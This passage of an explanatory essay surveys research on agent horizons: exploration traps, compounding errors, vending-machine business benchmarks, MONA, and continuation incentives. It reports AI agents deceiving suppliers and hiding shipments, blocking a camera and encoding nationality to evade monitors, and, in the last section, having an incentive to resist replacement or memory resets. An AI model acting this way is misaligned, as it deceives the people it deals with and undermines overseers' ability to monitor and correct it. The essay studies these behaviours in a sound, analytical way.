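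Reinforcement learning made the smallest model explore somewhat more, and an extra reward of 1 for each untried button it pressed raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. The simplest remedy, making the agent press every button once at the start, worked best, and with it the largest model did almost as well as the standard algorithm. These models were small even for 2025, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones.

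### When trying everything is fatal

Trying every action once is sensible only if no action does permanent damage. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that can learn to act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent only has to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it is, so it counts as optimal even if its past mistakes have left it in an inescapable trap.

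The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no policy in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Given this, any event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

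The proof shows that an agent that has to become optimal in every environment must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has opened a certain valve five times and plans never to open it again. In some possible environment that matches everything it has seen, opening the valve a sixth time would bring maximal rewards forever. To be optimal in that environment, the agent has to open the valve again, and the same argument applies to the seventh opening. If each opening carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred openings and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand.

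The theorem covers both short-sighted and far-sighted agents, but only if they explore enough to meet this standard. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe act always gives a reward of ½. A second act either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the second act at the start. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the act will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and another try is no longer worth losing the safe ½. Giving up in this way left the advertisers in Kaji and colleagues' model with a wrong belief, but it can keep an agent alive in a dangerous environment.

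Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by handing decisions to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor would and asks for help less and less. It is only as safe as the mentor, who must avoid the traps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a stronger guarantee for agents that can also apply what they learn in one state to similar states. The agent's total shortfall and number of requests both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, even though some mistakes are permanent.

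### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent with a good plan still has to carry it out, and in the commons game occasional slips ruined groups that had the right policy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The model received a list of words, each with a number, and in every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total.

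If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of a perfect record falls to *s*. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy on single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

The models did worse than a constant error rate would suggest. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models, which stayed more accurate than smaller ones after a long history of correct answers.

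This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake. The agent's record of its own acts is therefore part of its state, and a mistake harms later steps as well as the one in which it occurs.

Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Deleting the history also helped the other models, so an agent can sometimes perform better without a record of its past answers. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

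### Running a business for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's final net worth.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
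| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Every model broke down in some runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

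These scores are now out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. It also adds adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances for five recent models, again from a start of $500. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did best, with about $15,500 and $14,400. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came next with about $11,200, followed by Grok 4.7 with about $10,500. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, came last with about $9,200.

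Current models can keep a simple business going for a year, though Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Newer models do not always do better. In November 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recognised the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed only small orders and so missed out on wholesale prices.

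An agent's final balance in a business benchmark does little to explain why it did well. As *AutoVend* (2026) points out, a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them, so newer benchmarks also try to trace gains and losses to particular acts.

The length of the test also affects which behaviour looks best. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses based on their own ideas. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few businesses recover their starting costs in three days, so a ranking by profit over 77 hours favours an agent that hardly invests and is weak evidence about which model would do best over a year.

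### The case for deliberate short-sightedness

The year-long runs also show a danger of rewarding final results, since a bank balance includes any money gained by deception. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when dealing with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. An overseer may not recognise the first step as part of a hack, but ordinary reinforcement learning still reinforces that step because a high reward follows.

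MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to maximise only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for its current step. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the act will be later. With the machine, an overseer might add 2 points whenever a round leaves it in good condition. A myopic operator then compares 2 + 2 for gentle running with 3 for hard running, and runs the machine gently. The agent acts with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. It gains nothing from preparing a later hack unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

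Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Very simple tests, high measured reward, poor programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Hints about nationality in the summary | No effect of nationality on decisions |
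| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Camera blocked with one box, both boxes pushed in | One box pushed in |

In the first task, the reward for tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they checked the program. In the second, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, which the monitor did not detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

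The researchers varied the horizon in the third task, a small grid world. Agents that optimised further ahead were more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, agents with very short horizons often failed to do the task at all, and a medium horizon worked best. A designer can set a medium horizon by counting rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignoring later ones.

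MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack came back. The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible beforehand, not on how things turned out.

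The main drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later admired. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. The method also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still usually detect and correct.

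The experiments are also small. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write bad programs at first, so that training would have something to improve. The experiments do support a general rule that designers should reward distant results only where the measure of those results is trustworthy.

### A short-sighted objective with a far-sighted result

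Setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the situations they will later face. For example, a news recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes easier to predict.

Their simplest test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

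| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

If you double each payoff and then add 2, this problem becomes the one about the machine that wears out, with defecting equivalent to running the machine hard. A myopic agent should always defect, and agents that learned by policy gradient with a discount factor of 0 almost always did.

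The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning programs. Several agents learn side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents now often cooperated. Each agent's own learning still pushed it to defect, the equivalent of running the machine hard. But an operator that usually runs its machine gently tends to have a good machine when the agents are compared. It then earns 2 where a habitual hard runner earns 1, so the procedure copies its whole policy.

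This happened even when the procedure compared agents after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have the higher payoff. Selecting on that correlation favours the policy EDT would recommend if the present act counted as evidence about the previous one, although no agent in the experiment reasons that way.

Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each act's value, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. The estimates ignored the previous move. An operator that learns this way runs the machine gently and occasionally tries running it hard, which gives a reward of 3. If it then switches to running the machine hard, the machine is worn and the reward is only 1, so the estimate for running it hard falls and the operator switches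 back.

Krueger and colleagues found that they could largely prevent the effect by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. The method did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers, it does not show how strong the effect is on real platforms.

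The finding matters for MONA because developers rarely keep every agent they train. If a company trained several agents myopically and kept the one that made the most money after a year, it would be selecting whole policies by their long-term results.

### Continuation as a discount factor

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models personal AI agents that keep an account, a memory and a stream of tasks for months, using the idea that a discount factor can represent the chance of continuing. In the model, the agent is like an employee who can work hard or slack off without the employer knowing which. The agent's discount factor, *δ*, is the share of its future payoff that depends on its present identity surviving. If the operator replaces the agent or wipes its memory, *δ* is 0.

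Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 10 for each success. Working hard costs it 4 and succeeds 90% of the time, while slacking costs nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. Hard work is then worth 5 a period and slacking 6, so an agent with no future slacks. Now suppose the operator checks every result and stops all bonuses for good after the first failure. By Su's formula, the agent will work hard if *δ* is at least

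(6 − 5)/6 ≈ 0.17

This threshold is too low, because the proof assumes that slacking always ends the bonuses and hard work never does. In the example, hard work fails 10% of the time and slacking succeeds 60% of the time, so working hard improves the agent's chance of keeping its bonuses by only 30 percentage points. An agent that always works hard expects a total of 5/(1 − 0.9*δ*). Giving up 1 now is worthwhile if 0.3*δ* times that total is at least 1, which requires *δ* to be at least about 0.42.

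Su also writes that an agent with no future cannot sustain hard work however large the bonus is, but by the paper's own condition, a bonus above 13.33 would be enough in the example. The broader point, that an operator who expects to keep an agent can get the same effort with a smaller bonus, still holds.

It is uncertain whether language-model agents respond to continuation in this way. If training gave an agent no reason to care about later bonuses, it would not work harder to keep them. In Su's experiment with two real models and 240 runs, prompts that promised incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but that does not test whether the agent cares about its future. The evidence for continuation comes from a simulation in which Su programmed the agents to respond to it.

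If the mechanism works, it gives the agent a reason to resist replacement, and Su accepts that designers would have to limit this incentive. With a *δ* of 0.9, the agent in the example can expect to earn a total of about 26 from the relationship, more than five times what it earns in one period. It would therefore gain by preventing a reset whenever it gave up less to do so than it would lose in future earnings.
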